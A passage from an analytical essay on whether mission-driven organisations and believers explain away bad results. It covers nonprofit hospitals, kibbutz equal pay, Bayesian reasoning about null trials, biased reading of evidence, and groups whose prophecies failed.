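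So hospitals kept their staff and kept spending as much on treatment, but gave up some of the services they most likely offered because of their mission. These findings do not show whether hospitals protected charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for people who cannot afford to pay. A hospital could leave its charity care policy unchanged and still treat fewer poor patients if it closed the services those patients use most.

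These hospitals may have put their mission first even though they made cuts. Suppose a trauma centre loses $5 million a year and endowment income covers the loss. If that income falls to $2 million, the hospital has to find $3 million elsewhere, even if its directors care only about patients. They might reasonably close the service that does the least good for its cost and keep the profitable ones that pay for the rest. The cuts show that the hospitals had been giving up money for something and could then afford less of it, but not how much their directors valued it.

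A less flattering reading of the evidence is that almost any organisation might delay a new records system after a loss. *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms* found that nonprofit hospitals increased capital spending by 10 to 28 cents for every dollar they received from their financial assets, much as companies with shareholders do. The same study found that executive pay, other salaries and perks did not respond significantly to these changes in cash, so there is little sign that managers kept the extra money for themselves in good years.

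Comparing nonprofit and for-profit hospitals gives a better idea of how much the mission matters. In *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used confidential patient records to study what happened when hospitals became less able to borrow. Deaths rose more in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones, and the difference was concentrated among vulnerable patients. Gao and colleagues found that neither differences between the patients nor their choice of hospital explained this gap.

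Like the lack of cuts to treatment in 2008, this suggests that nonprofit hospitals protect the quality of care when money is short. But for-profit hospitals may have depended more on borrowing, in which case the same fall in credit would have hurt them more. The better chances of the nonprofits' patients would then be due as much to financial slack as to the hospitals' priorities.

### Communes that gave up equal pay

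Kibbutzim are communities in Israel whose members traditionally owned everything jointly and received equal incomes whatever work they did. Young socialist immigrants founded the first in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with about 120,000 members. Equality was a mission for the kibbutzim, since it was a large part of why they existed.

The founders also opposed hiring workers from outside, which they regarded as exploitation, but many kibbutzim came to do it. In *Organization and ideology*, Simons and Ingram (1997) studied kibbutzim's use of hired labour from 1951 to 1965. They argued that a kibbutz's socialism shaped its practices, but that social pressure and economic incentives from the surrounding society could weaken this effect. For example, a commune that owes money to an ordinary bank has to satisfy a lender who may not share its principles. Simons and Ingram found that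 such outside influences helped to explain the move to hired labour, along with a kibbutz's size, age and degree of industrialisation. Kibbutzim were giving up one of their principles while they were still growing, decades before their worst financial crisis.

Equal pay lasted longer. By the early 1980s kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge members' homes, improve dining halls and expand factories. High inflation made these debts easy to repay. In 1985 the government introduced a programme to stop inflation, with very high interest rates and loans linked to the cost of living, and many kibbutzim could no longer manage their debts. How badly a kibbutz suffered depended a good deal on when it had borrowed.

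Kibbutzim used to guarantee one another's debts, so a kibbutz in trouble could draw on the whole movement. In 1989 the government, the banks and the kibbutzim began negotiations that led to a new board, which ended this guarantee. Each kibbutz then had to live on its own resources, though the creditors did not order any of them to abandon equal pay.

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, built a simple model of why this mattered. People join a kibbutz before they know how much they will be able to earn, and each contributes assets worth K that they cannot take with them if they leave. Later, half of them turn out to be able to earn a high income H outside and the other half a low income L. If the kibbutz shares everything equally, each member receives

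(H + L)/2 + K

High earners will stay only if this is at least H, so equal pay can last only if

K ≥ (H − L)/2

Suppose high earners could make 100 outside and low earners 60. Equal sharing then keeps the high earners only if common wealth is at least 20 per member. The table shows the most equal pay that still keeps them.

| Common wealth per member | Pay of high earners | Pay of low earners |
|---|---|---|
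| 30 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 60 |

Shared wealth discourages members from leaving a kibbutz, because they lose their share when they go. If that wealth fell from 20 to 10, the kibbutz could still offer everyone an equal 90, but its high earners would leave for 100 elsewhere.

Abramitzky's model leaves out ideology, but it is easy to add. A high earner who could make 100 a year elsewhere but would give up 10 to live among equals would stay for 90, and the kibbutz could keep equal pay with half as much wealth. On this view, conviction and money can partly replace each other, so the poorer a kibbutz is, the more its members need to care about equality.

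To test the model, Abramitzky collected data on 184 kibbutzim, 70% of the total, leaving out religious ones and about 40 that had not yet decided how equal to be. After the crisis they ranged from full equal sharing to a "safety net" system, in which a large part of a member's income depended on their own earnings. A kibbutz of average wealth had about a 14% chance of still sharing everything equally, compared with about 26% for one richer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between kibbutzim).

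Ideology mattered too. Of the two main kibbutz federations, Artzi was more socialist than Takam, and membership of Artzi raised the estimated chance of full equality from 13.5% to 23%. Equality also declined more in kibbutzim where support for socialist parties had fallen most over the previous 20 years.

Abramitzky concluded that wealth mattered more than ideology because wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in equality and ideology alone explained 6%. Together they explained 17%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The ranking is also doubtful because more than 90% of kibbutz votes went to left-wing parties before the crisis, so ideology varied little between kibbutzim. Socialism therefore cannot explain much of the difference between them, even if none of them would exist without it. The abstract of the journal version, *The Limits of Equality* (2008), no longer ranked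 the two.

More than 20% of members left their kibbutz between 1983 and 1995, while equal pay was still in force. Abramitzky found that members who had finished high school were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and that those in highly skilled occupations were also more likely to go. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people, but socialist voting made no detectable difference to how many left. Ideology seems to have influenced what those who stayed decided about pay, but not to have kept others from leaving. Those who left were also hard to replace. Kibbutz Negba went 15 years without a new member, according to Stanford Magazine.

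All this assumes that the crisis hit kibbutzim more or less at random. It was not quite random, because some had expanded their industries too fast with borrowed money. If those kibbutzim were already losing interest in equality, that might explain both their debts and their later reforms. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism* and found that the severity of the crisis was unrelated to how a kibbutz had voted before it, to whether it belonged to a more left-wing federation, and to when it had stopped having children sleep in communal houses.

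They also found that the crisis changed what members believed. In the kibbutzim that suffered most, the ratio of votes for other parties to votes for the left rose by 18 percentage points, and the effect lasted for more than 20 years. Surveys of thousands of members showed a similar shift away from socialism and towards market wages. Agreements to reduce the debts restored members' trust in their kibbutz's leaders within about seven years, but not their faith in a socialist economy. Many kibbutzim introduced market wages from the end of the 1990s, which moved opinion further in the same direction. But these reforms account for only 11% to 16% of the crisis's effect, by a rough calculation.

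Abramitzky and colleagues think the votes most likely changed because members took the crisis as proof that an equal economy could not last. On this reading, members treated a resource shortfall as a method shortfall. Some of the votes may have changed for other reasons, such as security or disappointment with the left's national leaders. Members did not give up the whole mission, because after the reforms they became more committed to supporting one another through a safety net, even as they turned against equal pay.

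Members may even have learned too much from the crisis. They changed their minds more in kibbutzim with greater losses, although all kibbutzim had roughly the same economic system and luck in the timing of loans helped to determine which suffered most. The crisis may have been good evidence against that system, but it was hardly better evidence in one kibbutz than in another, and members of lucky kibbutzim could read about the others in the newspaper. Members seem to have given more weight to the results that hurt them personally, whereas according to the pessimistic argument, people with a mission will discount bad results.

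### How long tolerance lasts

Premise 1 holds up fairly well for the mills and for the kibbutzim until the 1980s. In both, people knowingly accepted less money for decades in exchange for something they valued more. The hospitals are a more doubtful case because they gave up part of their mission as soon as they had less money.

Family mills could cover the cost of putting the mission first with savings and with relatives who would work for low wages, hospitals with their endowments, and kibbutzim with help from one another. While these reserves lasted, people did not have to ask how much the mission was worth to them. Once the reserves shrank, they had to choose, and some of what had looked like commitment turned out to depend on having money to spare. But commitment still made a difference. Founding families held out longer than later generations, and Artzi kibbutzim kept equal pay more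 often than the rest.

The people who make the sacrifice must also be willing to continue. A family that owns its mill can decide for itself, and relatives who work there for little pay may have few better options. A kibbutz that voted to stay equal could not stop its engineers from leaving, and their departure made equality more expensive for everyone else. This suggests that an organisation with a mission is most vulnerable when it relies on people who could easily earn more elsewhere and who believe in the mission less than its leaders do.

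Some goals may require more regular spending than others. A family that keeps control of its mill accepts lower sales and a greater risk of failure, but keeping control requires no monthly payment. A trauma centre has to pay its surgeons, so a shortage of money affects it quickly. Organisations that sell goods or services to fund a mission, such as microfinance lenders, are probably more like the hospitals than the mills, although none of these studies included them.

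The kibbutzim were also slow to stop tolerating poor performance. They were in serious trouble from 1985, but most of the reforms came more than ten years later. In 1990 they had crushing debts, were losing many of their most educated members and still paid everyone the same. An observer at the time might well have concluded that they would never reform.

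## When it is reasonable to discount a bad result

It is sometimes right to explain a bad result away. Trials can miss real effects, and someone with good reasons to believe in a programme should not disregard them all because of one disappointing figure. The second and third premises of the pessimistic argument are that people with a mission can explain bad results away and want to. To tell whether an organisation does this too much, we first need some idea of how much discounting is fair.

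### What one bad trial should do to confidence

Suppose the vaccination charity's managers are 90% sure that their text reminders bring more children to the clinics. They run a trial, and it finds no effect. Trials can be wrong, so suppose that this kind finds nothing 20% of the time if the reminders work and 95% of the time if they do not. (Researchers often design trials to roughly these standards.)

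Imagine 1,000 charities in the same position. In 900 of them the reminders work, but 180 of those 900 run a trial that finds no effect. In the other 100 the reminders do nothing, and 95 of those run a trial that finds no effect. So 275 charities find no effect, and the reminders work in 180 of them, or 65%. The managers should be less confident than before, but should still think the reminders probably work.

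The general rule is Bayes's theorem, which is simplest when written in odds, the chance that the programme works divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × P(result if it works) / P(result if it does not)

For a null result the last fraction is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The managers start with odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 1.9 to 1 after one null result, 0.4 to 1 after a second and 0.08 to 1 after a third. The table converts these odds into percentages and adds two other starting points.

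| Confidence at the start | After one null result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 81% | 48% |
| 90% | 65% | 29% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 4% | 1% |

Two fair-minded groups can therefore read the same trial and disagree about what to do. This defence is weakened by the fact that the theorem takes the starting confidence as given. The arithmetic is the same whether managers are 99% sure because reminders have worked in ten other districts or because the reminders were their own idea. The calculation also assumes that each trial is independent of the last. If all three used the same faulty list of phone numbers, the second and third add almost no evidence.

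The right decision depends on the alternatives as well as on the managers' confidence in the reminders. Suppose the reminders would bring in 40 more children a year if they work, while opening one clinic in the evenings would cost the same and bring in 20 for certain. At 90% confidence, the expected gain from the reminders is 36 children a year. After the first null result, confidence falls to 65% and the expected gain to 26, so the managers should keep the reminders. After the second, the expected gain is only 11, and they should switch to the evening clinic.

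They should also want that second trial. If they run it and act on the result, they can expect to help about 30 children a year instead of 26, because they will probably find out if they are wasting their money. So a fair-minded organisation might well keep a programme after one bad result, but it would normally be keen to test it again unless testing is very expensive.

### How belief in a useless programme can only rise

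If the managers accept good results and ignore bad ones, their estimate of the odds that the reminders work can rise but never fall. A trial of this kind finds an effect 80% of the time if the reminders work and 5% of the time if they do not, so each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Each null result leaves the odds unchanged.

If the reminders are useless, about one trial in twenty will find an effect by chance. After twenty trials with one such fluke, the biased managers will have gone from 90% to over 99% confident that the reminders work. Managers who counted all twenty results would be almost certain that the reminders do nothing. Even sceptics who began at 10% would reach 64% if they overlooked the nineteen failures.

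Few people ignore bad news completely, and partial bias works differently. Let w be the weight that managers give a null result, so that it multiplies the odds by 0.21 to the power w. With w = 1 they treat it fairly, and with w = 0 they ignore it. For a useless programme, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per trial is

0.95 × w × ln(0.21) + 0.05 × ln(16) ≈ 0.14 − 1.48w

This is negative as long as w is above about 0.09. Managers who give bad results half their proper weight still reach the same doubts eventually, but only after twice as many bad results.

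The problem is worse when the evidence is poor. A noisier trial might find nothing 50% of the time if the programme works and 70% of the time if it does not. The same calculation then gives a threshold of about 0.65. Managers who give null results 60% of their proper weight, which seems a moderate discount, will on average become more confident in a useless programme with each trial.

So the second and third premises are much stronger together than apart. People who want to explain results away will mostly just learn late if the results are clear, but a moderate bias can stop them from learning at all if the results are noisy, as they often are for missions.

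### Telling fair discounting from bias

After a single null result, a fair-minded charity and a biased one may both keep the programme and criticise the trial, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart.

One way to judge whether managers are right to discount a bad result is to ask whether they examine good results as hard. Managers who believe in their programme do have more reason to suspect a bad result. Suppose one trial in ten is botched and finds no effect whether or not the programme works. After a null result, managers who were 90% sure of their programme should put the chance of a botched trial at about 29%, while sceptics who were 10% sure should put it at about 11%. Believers are therefore entitled to check for errors, but if they check only after bad results, they will miss the faulty trials that make the programme look good. To avoid this, they can make the same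 checks on every trial before anyone knows the result, such as whether the messages arrived and whether the clinics recorded attendance properly.

Another sign is the timing of managers' objections to a metric. If they said before the trial that attendance is a poor measure of vaccination, their complaint cannot be a reaction to the result. A later objection may still be correct. For example, if the phone company never sent the texts, the trial did not test their effect, and the company's records can show whether they were sent. A later objection is more suspicious if nobody can check it, or if managers would have overlooked the same fault in a trial with a good result.

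Managers can also say in advance what result would change their decision. For the reminders, this would be two null results from sound trials. The commitment is of little use if they choose a result that is very unlikely, such as ten failures in a row, or if they reinterpret it once the results arrive. A religious group that names a date for the end of the world makes an unusually clear commitment of this kind, yet its members may still not accept the outcome.

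### Figures that contradict a politician's views

In November 2014 a team of political scientists emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part in a survey. Danish councils are responsible for schools and roads, and whether private firms should provide such services is contested there. The researchers asked councillors how far they preferred public provision, and later showed them invented figures for two suppliers and asked which had performed better. In one example, 84% of parents were satisfied at one school and 75% at the other, but councillors saw only raw numbers and had to work out the rates.

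When the suppliers were labelled A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on public services made no clear difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", their views had a large effect. An estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose views the figures supported answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

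This does not look like fair discounting, because the survey asked only which supplier did better according to the figures. A councillor who has seen several bad private schools may reasonably doubt that a private school is better, whatever one set of figures shows, but that experience has no bearing on which of two rates is higher. The bias seems to take effect before councillors consider how much weight the figures deserve. However, the survey did not allow "don't know" as an answer, and a wrong answer had no consequences, so some busy councillors may have skipped the arithmetic and guessed from what they already believed. They might read a real report more carefully.

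In a further experiment, councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation after injuries, all favouring the same provider. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the effect of prejudice. Instead, when the private provider was ahead, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points.

The researchers' own summary, Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, concludes that more evidence made politicians rely more on their prior attitudes, but the data support a narrower claim. The gap in accuracy between councillors who liked the result and those who disliked it grew mainly because the first group became better at reading it, going from 77% to 92% correct, while the second changed little. That growth was statistically significant only when comparing five sets of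 figures with one, and only when the private provider did better. Extra evidence therefore did not help the councillors who disliked the result, though it may not have harmed them.

About 1,000 ordinary Danes took the same survey two years later. Their answers showed a similar bias overall and did not differ significantly from the politicians'. Their views distorted how they read the figures about schools but not those about roads, a less political subject. This weakly suggests that people misread figures more when they care more about the subject, which would support the third premise.

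### Choosing the more flattering metric

In 2004 Disney faced a takeover threat and had a weak share price. An interviewer asked its chief executive, Michael Eisner, why the company should not bring in somebody new, as it had when it was in similar trouble in 1984. Eisner cited the film studio's record, the sports network, the theme parks and the cash flow, and said the company's position had never been stronger. Audia and Brion (2006), in *Reluctant to change*, use this exchange to introduce the question of which metric managers act on when one is good and another is bad.

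If managers use sequential attention, as Cyert and March expected, they will try to fix the most important metric first, however well a less important one is doing. Research on self-enhancement, the tendency to interpret information in ways that make oneself look good, suggests instead that managers will treat good results on the less important metric as a reason to change less. An unbiased manager would give each metric the same weight whether its results were good or bad.

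Audia and Brion asked 89 undergraduates to play the general manager of a radio station. They told the students that audience share was the most critical metric and that the time listeners spent tuned in mattered less. Each student read that share had either fallen from 5% to 1% or risen to 9%, and that listening time had either fallen from 10 hours a week to 2 or risen to 18. The students then decided how much of the programming to change.

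| Audience share | Listening time | Average share of programming changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | 56% |
| Fell | Rose | 38% |
| Rose | Fell | 31% |
| Rose | Rose | 21% |

Good listening time reduced the planned change by 18 points when audience share had fallen and by 10 points when it had risen. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and Audia and Brion conclude that students took listening time into account only when it made them look better. That conclusion is too strong, because an unbiased student would make the same reduction in both cases, and the difference between 18 and 10 was not significant. Audia and Brion respond that the standard test often misses patterns like the one they predicted. That may be so, but their main claim still lacks direct support.

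Their other results are more persuasive. Several days earlier, the students had filled in a questionnaire comparing themselves with their peers. When share had fallen, good listening time reduced the planned change by 25 points among those who rated themselves most highly, compared with 8 points among the rest. The groups had only 9 to 12 students each, but the difference is what we would expect if people use the flattering metric to protect their self-image.

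Audia and Brion also asked the students which metric had mattered more in their own assessment. Of those with poor share and good listening time, 71% gave listening time more importance than the instructions had, compared with 50% of the others. Many students therefore promoted listening time without a flattering reason to do so, perhaps because they disagreed with the instructions.

The second half of the study covered eight American makers of hard disk drives, with 88 firm-years of data. The firms' main metric was revenue growth, and profitability came second. When growth had fallen below the previous year's, firms whose profitability had risen launched about 35% fewer new products than firms whose profitability had also fallen. The 35% is Audia and Brion's figure; their coefficient implies about 30% if the two rates are compared directly. When growth was good, profitability made no clear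 difference to the number of launches.

Here too, the estimates of the two effects are too imprecise to show that one is larger. There is also an innocent explanation, since profits matter to a company and a more profitable one has less to fix. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023), in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, report a related pattern among pharmaceutical firms. Those that missed their main goal but met a secondary one searched less for solutions in unfamiliar technologies and outside the firm.

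An organisation with a mission usually has more metrics to choose from than a radio station does. If the vaccination charity's coverage falls, its managers can point to the number of leaflets it gave out, say it has raised awareness, or argue that coverage would have fallen further without it. Any of these claims may be true, but people seem to judge themselves more generously when a standard is vague. Audia and Brion cite research in which students rated themselves more favourably for class participation than for attendance, which anyone can count. They also cite a study of leading business schools that did worse than expected in a magazine ranking. Members of these schools often dismissed the ranking and emphasised things their school did well.

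This supports the second premise, but it gives little reason to think organisations with a mission are worse than others, because the radio managers were students and the disk-drive makers were ordinary companies. Commitment to a mission could even make people more honest about methods, since somebody who badly wants children vaccinated has good reason to find out whether the text messages work. The danger is greater for someone who designed the text messages or has spent years telling donors about them.

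Audia and Brion suggest that people tend to assess themselves more realistically when they expect questions before they decide, and concentrate on defending what they did when they face questions only after a failure. They did not test this themselves. If it is right, a charity's board will learn more by asking managers before a trial what would change their minds than by demanding an explanation afterwards.

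### Mixed results can also prompt learning

Switching to a more flattering metric is only one response to mixed results. *The Plural of Goal*, a theoretical paper in the tradition of Cyert and March, argues that when outcomes on several goals conflict, success and failure become a matter of interpretation. It discusses two responses besides self-enhancement. People may fight over the interpretation, as Labour's factions did after 1979, so that an organisation's official view of its results depends on who wins. Or they may accept that the results are ambiguous and learn from them.

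Chambers, Alves and Aceves (2025), in *Learning from Inconsistent Performance Feedback*, provide evidence for that last possibility. They used a laboratory experiment and more than ten years of records from an online community to study people whose evaluators disagreed about the quality of their work. After mixed feedback, people changed their strategies less, as earlier research would predict. But they also tried harder to find out which strategies worked well, which helped to explain why they later did better.

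A study that recorded only changes of strategy would have counted these people as failing to learn. In the reminders example, too, the best response to one null result was to keep the programme and run another trial. So when managers leave a programme alone after a bad result, it helps to look at whether they try to learn more, for example by running a better trial or talking to the parents who ignored the texts. If they don't, it is harder to believe that they are waiting for clearer evidence.

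The finding may not fully apply to organisations with a mission. Members of an online community can get more feedback quickly and cheaply, but a charity may need two years and a large grant to run another trial, and its managers may fear what donors will do if that trial also fails.

### When persistence is reasonable

An organisation should expect some projects to look bad for a long time. Suppose a group is campaigning to change a law, and a sound campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year while a hopeless one has no chance. If the members begin 90% sure that their campaign is sound, each year without success multiplies the odds that it is by 0.9. They should still be 76% sure after ten years of failure and 52% sure after twenty. They could reasonably continue for two decades without success, or for longer if the law would do a great deal of good.

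This is a serious objection to treating years of poor results as proof of dogmatism. But by the same calculation, confidence should fall a little every year, to 28% after thirty years. Members cannot justify being as sure in the twentieth year as they were in the first by saying that such things take time. Early successes may also be weak evidence if early failures are, so a group that dismisses a bad first year should not cite a good one in its fundraising letters.

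A long project can also produce evidence before it succeeds. The campaigners might expect to find a sponsor in parliament within three years and win a committee vote within eight. If they write this down at the start, an outsider can later judge their progress against those original expectations rather than against what the campaigners now say was realistic. Some projects have no such milestones, which makes persistence harder to assess but not necessarily wrong.

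The other good reason to persist is that the metric may be a poor proxy for the mission. If the charity starts vaccinating children at home, attendance at its clinics will fall even though it is serving its mission better. Managers would be wrong to cut the home visits to restore attendance. They should change the metric instead, even though to outsiders this looks just like the switch to a more flattering one.

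The two cases differ in whether the new explanation could turn out to be false. If home visits account for the fall in attendance, the charity's records should show that the increase in children vaccinated at home is about as large as the decrease at the clinics. Both the managers and their critics can check this. The managers should also be willing to apply the new metric to earlier years, when attendance was rising and nobody questioned that measure.

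## What believers do when a central prediction fails

The third premise claims that committed people want to explain bad results away. If so, religious groups that announce a date for the end of the world should show how far such people will go. The best-known study of one of these groups concluded that believers become more convinced after the prediction fails, which is further than the premise requires. No amount of prior confidence could justify that, because a failed prediction is never a reason to believe more.

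*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, helped to launch the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions, and try to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a failed prophecy could reduce the discomfort by admitting the mistake, but that is painful. It may be easier to excuse the failure and persuade other people to believe the prophecy too, because a belief seems more plausible when others share it.

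Festinger and his colleagues expected stronger belief and more recruiting only under five conditions:

1. Members believe the prediction deeply.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
3. It is specific enough to be proved wrong.
4. There is undeniable evidence that it was wrong.
5. Members have the support of fellow believers.

The three psychologists tested this on the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that the group made little effort to recruit before the date and turned most reporters away. When no saucer came, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread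 so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then contacted the press themselves. Some followers drifted away, but the psychologists reported that the most committed kept their faith.

### What the researchers' notes contain

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) disputes most of this, using UFO magazines of the time and the researchers' notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers.

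The group was recruiting long before December. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two main followers, sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and that apparently none printed it. But Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse* magazine, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings. In messages that Martin wrote down that spring, the extraterrestrials told her to spread the news.

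The psychologists also treated similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists did not count this as serious recruiting. When she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, they took it as a sign of new zeal. They could reply that a saucer had already failed to arrive by the 18th. But that reply also weakens some of Kelly's evidence, such as a note by Riecken from the same day about "a great deal of proselytizing". The magazine letters and the planned book are better evidence because they date from months earlier.

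The researchers also interfered. Martin had told Riecken that he was "the favorite son of the Most God", and members looked to him for guidance. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his supposed doubts. Laughead answered with a speech about how he had left himself no way back and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as support for the theory. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing, and the message about the cancelled flood followed.

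Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the whole episode. This overstates his role a little, since Martin had already written an explanation, which Riecken then rejected. But Riecken may well have decided whether the group accepted an explanation. Another observer invented a dream about being rescued from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, researchers and observers made up about a third of the group, so they supplied much of the social support that the theory requires.

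Festinger's two accounts of the members' faith are hard to reconcile. According to the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed, and 18 could hardly count as members. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

The group broke up soon after the prediction failed. Kelly says that Martin recanted, citing a 1955 magazine interview in which she said she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". In the same article, Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. But neither admitted a mistake. Martin denied having expected what she had told people to expect, and Laughead reinterpreted the prophecy. Martin's later teaching is stronger evidence for Kelly's claim. She taught for decades under another name, and the 24 volumes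 her followers compiled neither defend the prediction nor repeat the message about the cancelled flood. Kelly found no sign that Laughead or his wife later promoted the prediction or the message.

Kelly's evidence on recruiting is strong enough that the book should no longer count as proof that failure makes believers recruit harder. Why the group broke up is less certain. Festinger and his colleagues blamed legal trouble, and the group did have a lot of it. A court had taken custody of Laughead's youngest daughter, and on 27 December members fled Martin's house because they expected the police.

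### Defenders of the theory

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting is narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general. Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues used a stricter standard. They counted the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, as proved wrong about that date, not about Christianity. Long before Kelly's study, Stone (2009) made a similar complaint in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, arguing that scholars had come to judge Festinger's theory by recruiting alone.

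Cognitive dissonance also has support that does not depend on Martin. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column that Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote in reply to a critical New Yorker article, points to thousands of later experiments. In one from 1975, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who believed the article was genuine then professed stronger belief in his divinity. In a large 2024 replication of a different experiment, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, as predicted, but they did not move further when they had more choice about writing it. The column objects that even the people with little choice felt fairly free to refuse.

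These experiments make it plausible that people defend a threatened belief, but they do not show that a group can keep this up for months or years. According to the column, the theory predicted stronger belief only under the five conditions. Researchers have observed a group that met all five.

### The bombs that did not fall

Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter fallout shelters. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and many ran up large bills building shelters. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins joined the group a month beforehand, with Jensen's permission, to repeat Festinger's study, and waited in three of the shelters. They described what happened in *When the Bombs Drop* (1983).

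At 5:55 nothing happened, and nobody mentioned it. Later that evening a large group from one shelter ate at a restaurant, mostly in silence. At the first meeting afterwards, Jensen told his followers to teach as they never had before and brought a large box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped and attendance dropped sharply, although nobody left the sect for six months. Some members took months to admit to Balch and colleagues how shaken they had been, so an observer who left after a week might have taken their calm as a sign that they still firmly believed.

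Researchers kept returning to the sect. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) covers a period in which Jensen and his assistant, Neal Chase, set twenty dates for various disasters between 1980 and 1995. The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they issued press releases, sought interviews and called for more recruits. They said that the prophecy had come true spiritually, that they had miscalculated, or that God was testing the group. After more than half a dozen failures, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record".

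Ordinary members, by contrast, made hardly any preparations before the second date, in 1986, and some suggested in advance that God might only be testing them again. By the mid-1990s most of them ignored the dates. One of Jensen's staunchest supporters advised prospective members not to trust Chase's predictions. Members rightly gave each new prediction less weight, though they never said that Jensen was a false prophet. The sect's press releases did not show this change.

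Other groups fall in between. In a 1962 study by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, 135 members of a Christian sect, the Church of the True Word, went into shelters to await a nuclear attack, and 103 stayed for 42 days. Kelly counts the study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. But Balch and colleagues describe the same members as firm in their beliefs and still convinced that war was imminent, though they did not recruit despite many opportunities.

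Jehovah's Witnesses are far more numerous and have predicted the end several times. Joseph Zygmunt found in 1970 that failed dates reduced their recruiting. Many Witnesses expected the end in 1975. After that year, the number of door-to-door preachers in the Netherlands fell by 9% and the number of full-time preachers by 38%, according to Richard Singelenberg's figures, cited in Wikipedia's *History of Jehovah's Witnesses*. Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult, Says Defector* reports that the Witnesses grew substantially after the date was announced in 1966, until baptisms fell by a third in 1976.

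Part of this drop may have little to do with lost faith. People who took up full-time preaching because they thought little time was left would have had reason to return to ordinary jobs, and the deadline may have brought forward baptisms that would have happened anyway. The failure did not stop the movement in the long run, and in 1997 Stark and Iannaccone set out to explain why it was growing so fast.

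### Do most groups survive?

Dawson (1999) reviewed studies of failed prophecies and found that some groups survived and recruited more, some survived but recruited less or not at all, and others collapsed. He concluded that many groups survive, but his standard for survival is lenient. He counts Martin's group as having survived "for a time" and a Japanese group, Ichigen no Miya, as having "barely" survived.

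Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that collapse is the most common outcome and that survivorship bias has hidden this. Groups that last are easier to find and study than groups that disappear. Suppose 100 groups make failed predictions and 30 survive. If researchers find 90% of the survivors but 10% of the rest, they will study 27 groups that survived and 7 that collapsed, and conclude that about 79% of groups survive when the true figure is 30%.

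Kelly also thinks that earlier reviewers misclassified cases. In his study of Martin's group, he reports that of five groups that J. Gordon Melton's earlier review had counted as survivors, two broke up at once, one lost much of its membership, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source acknowledged it no longer existed.

This is a good reason to distrust the claim that most groups survive, but it does not show that failed prophecies caused the others to break up. Small groups often break up for other reasons. Kelly cites a historian of the UFO movement who found that local flying saucer clubs broke up quickly, some within months, because of quarrels and personality clashes. To find out how much a failed prophecy harms a group, researchers would have to compare these groups with similar ones that never set a date, ideally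 starting before anyone knew the outcome.

It also matters what has survived, since a group can outlast its prediction and a belief can outlast the group.

| Group | The group itself | The failed prediction | The wider belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's followers | Soon broke up | Leaders stopped promoting it | Leaders still believed in alien messages |
| Church of the True Word | Stayed together | Members still expected war | Remained firm |
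| Jensen's sect | Survived, with fewer than 90 known members in 1994 | Most members came to ignore new dates | Remaining members still believed in Jensen's mission |

### What seems to help a group last

Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that outsiders exaggerate the importance of the predicted date. The prediction is usually only one part of a system of beliefs, rituals and friendships, so members can admit to having misunderstood one detail and keep the rest. Most often they decide that the event took place invisibly. This helps explain why the members in Missoula went back to studying basic Baha'i teachings. But it is hard to measure beforehand how central a prediction is to a group, and inferring this from the group's collapse would be circular, just as it would be to infer a party's primary goal from its reactions.

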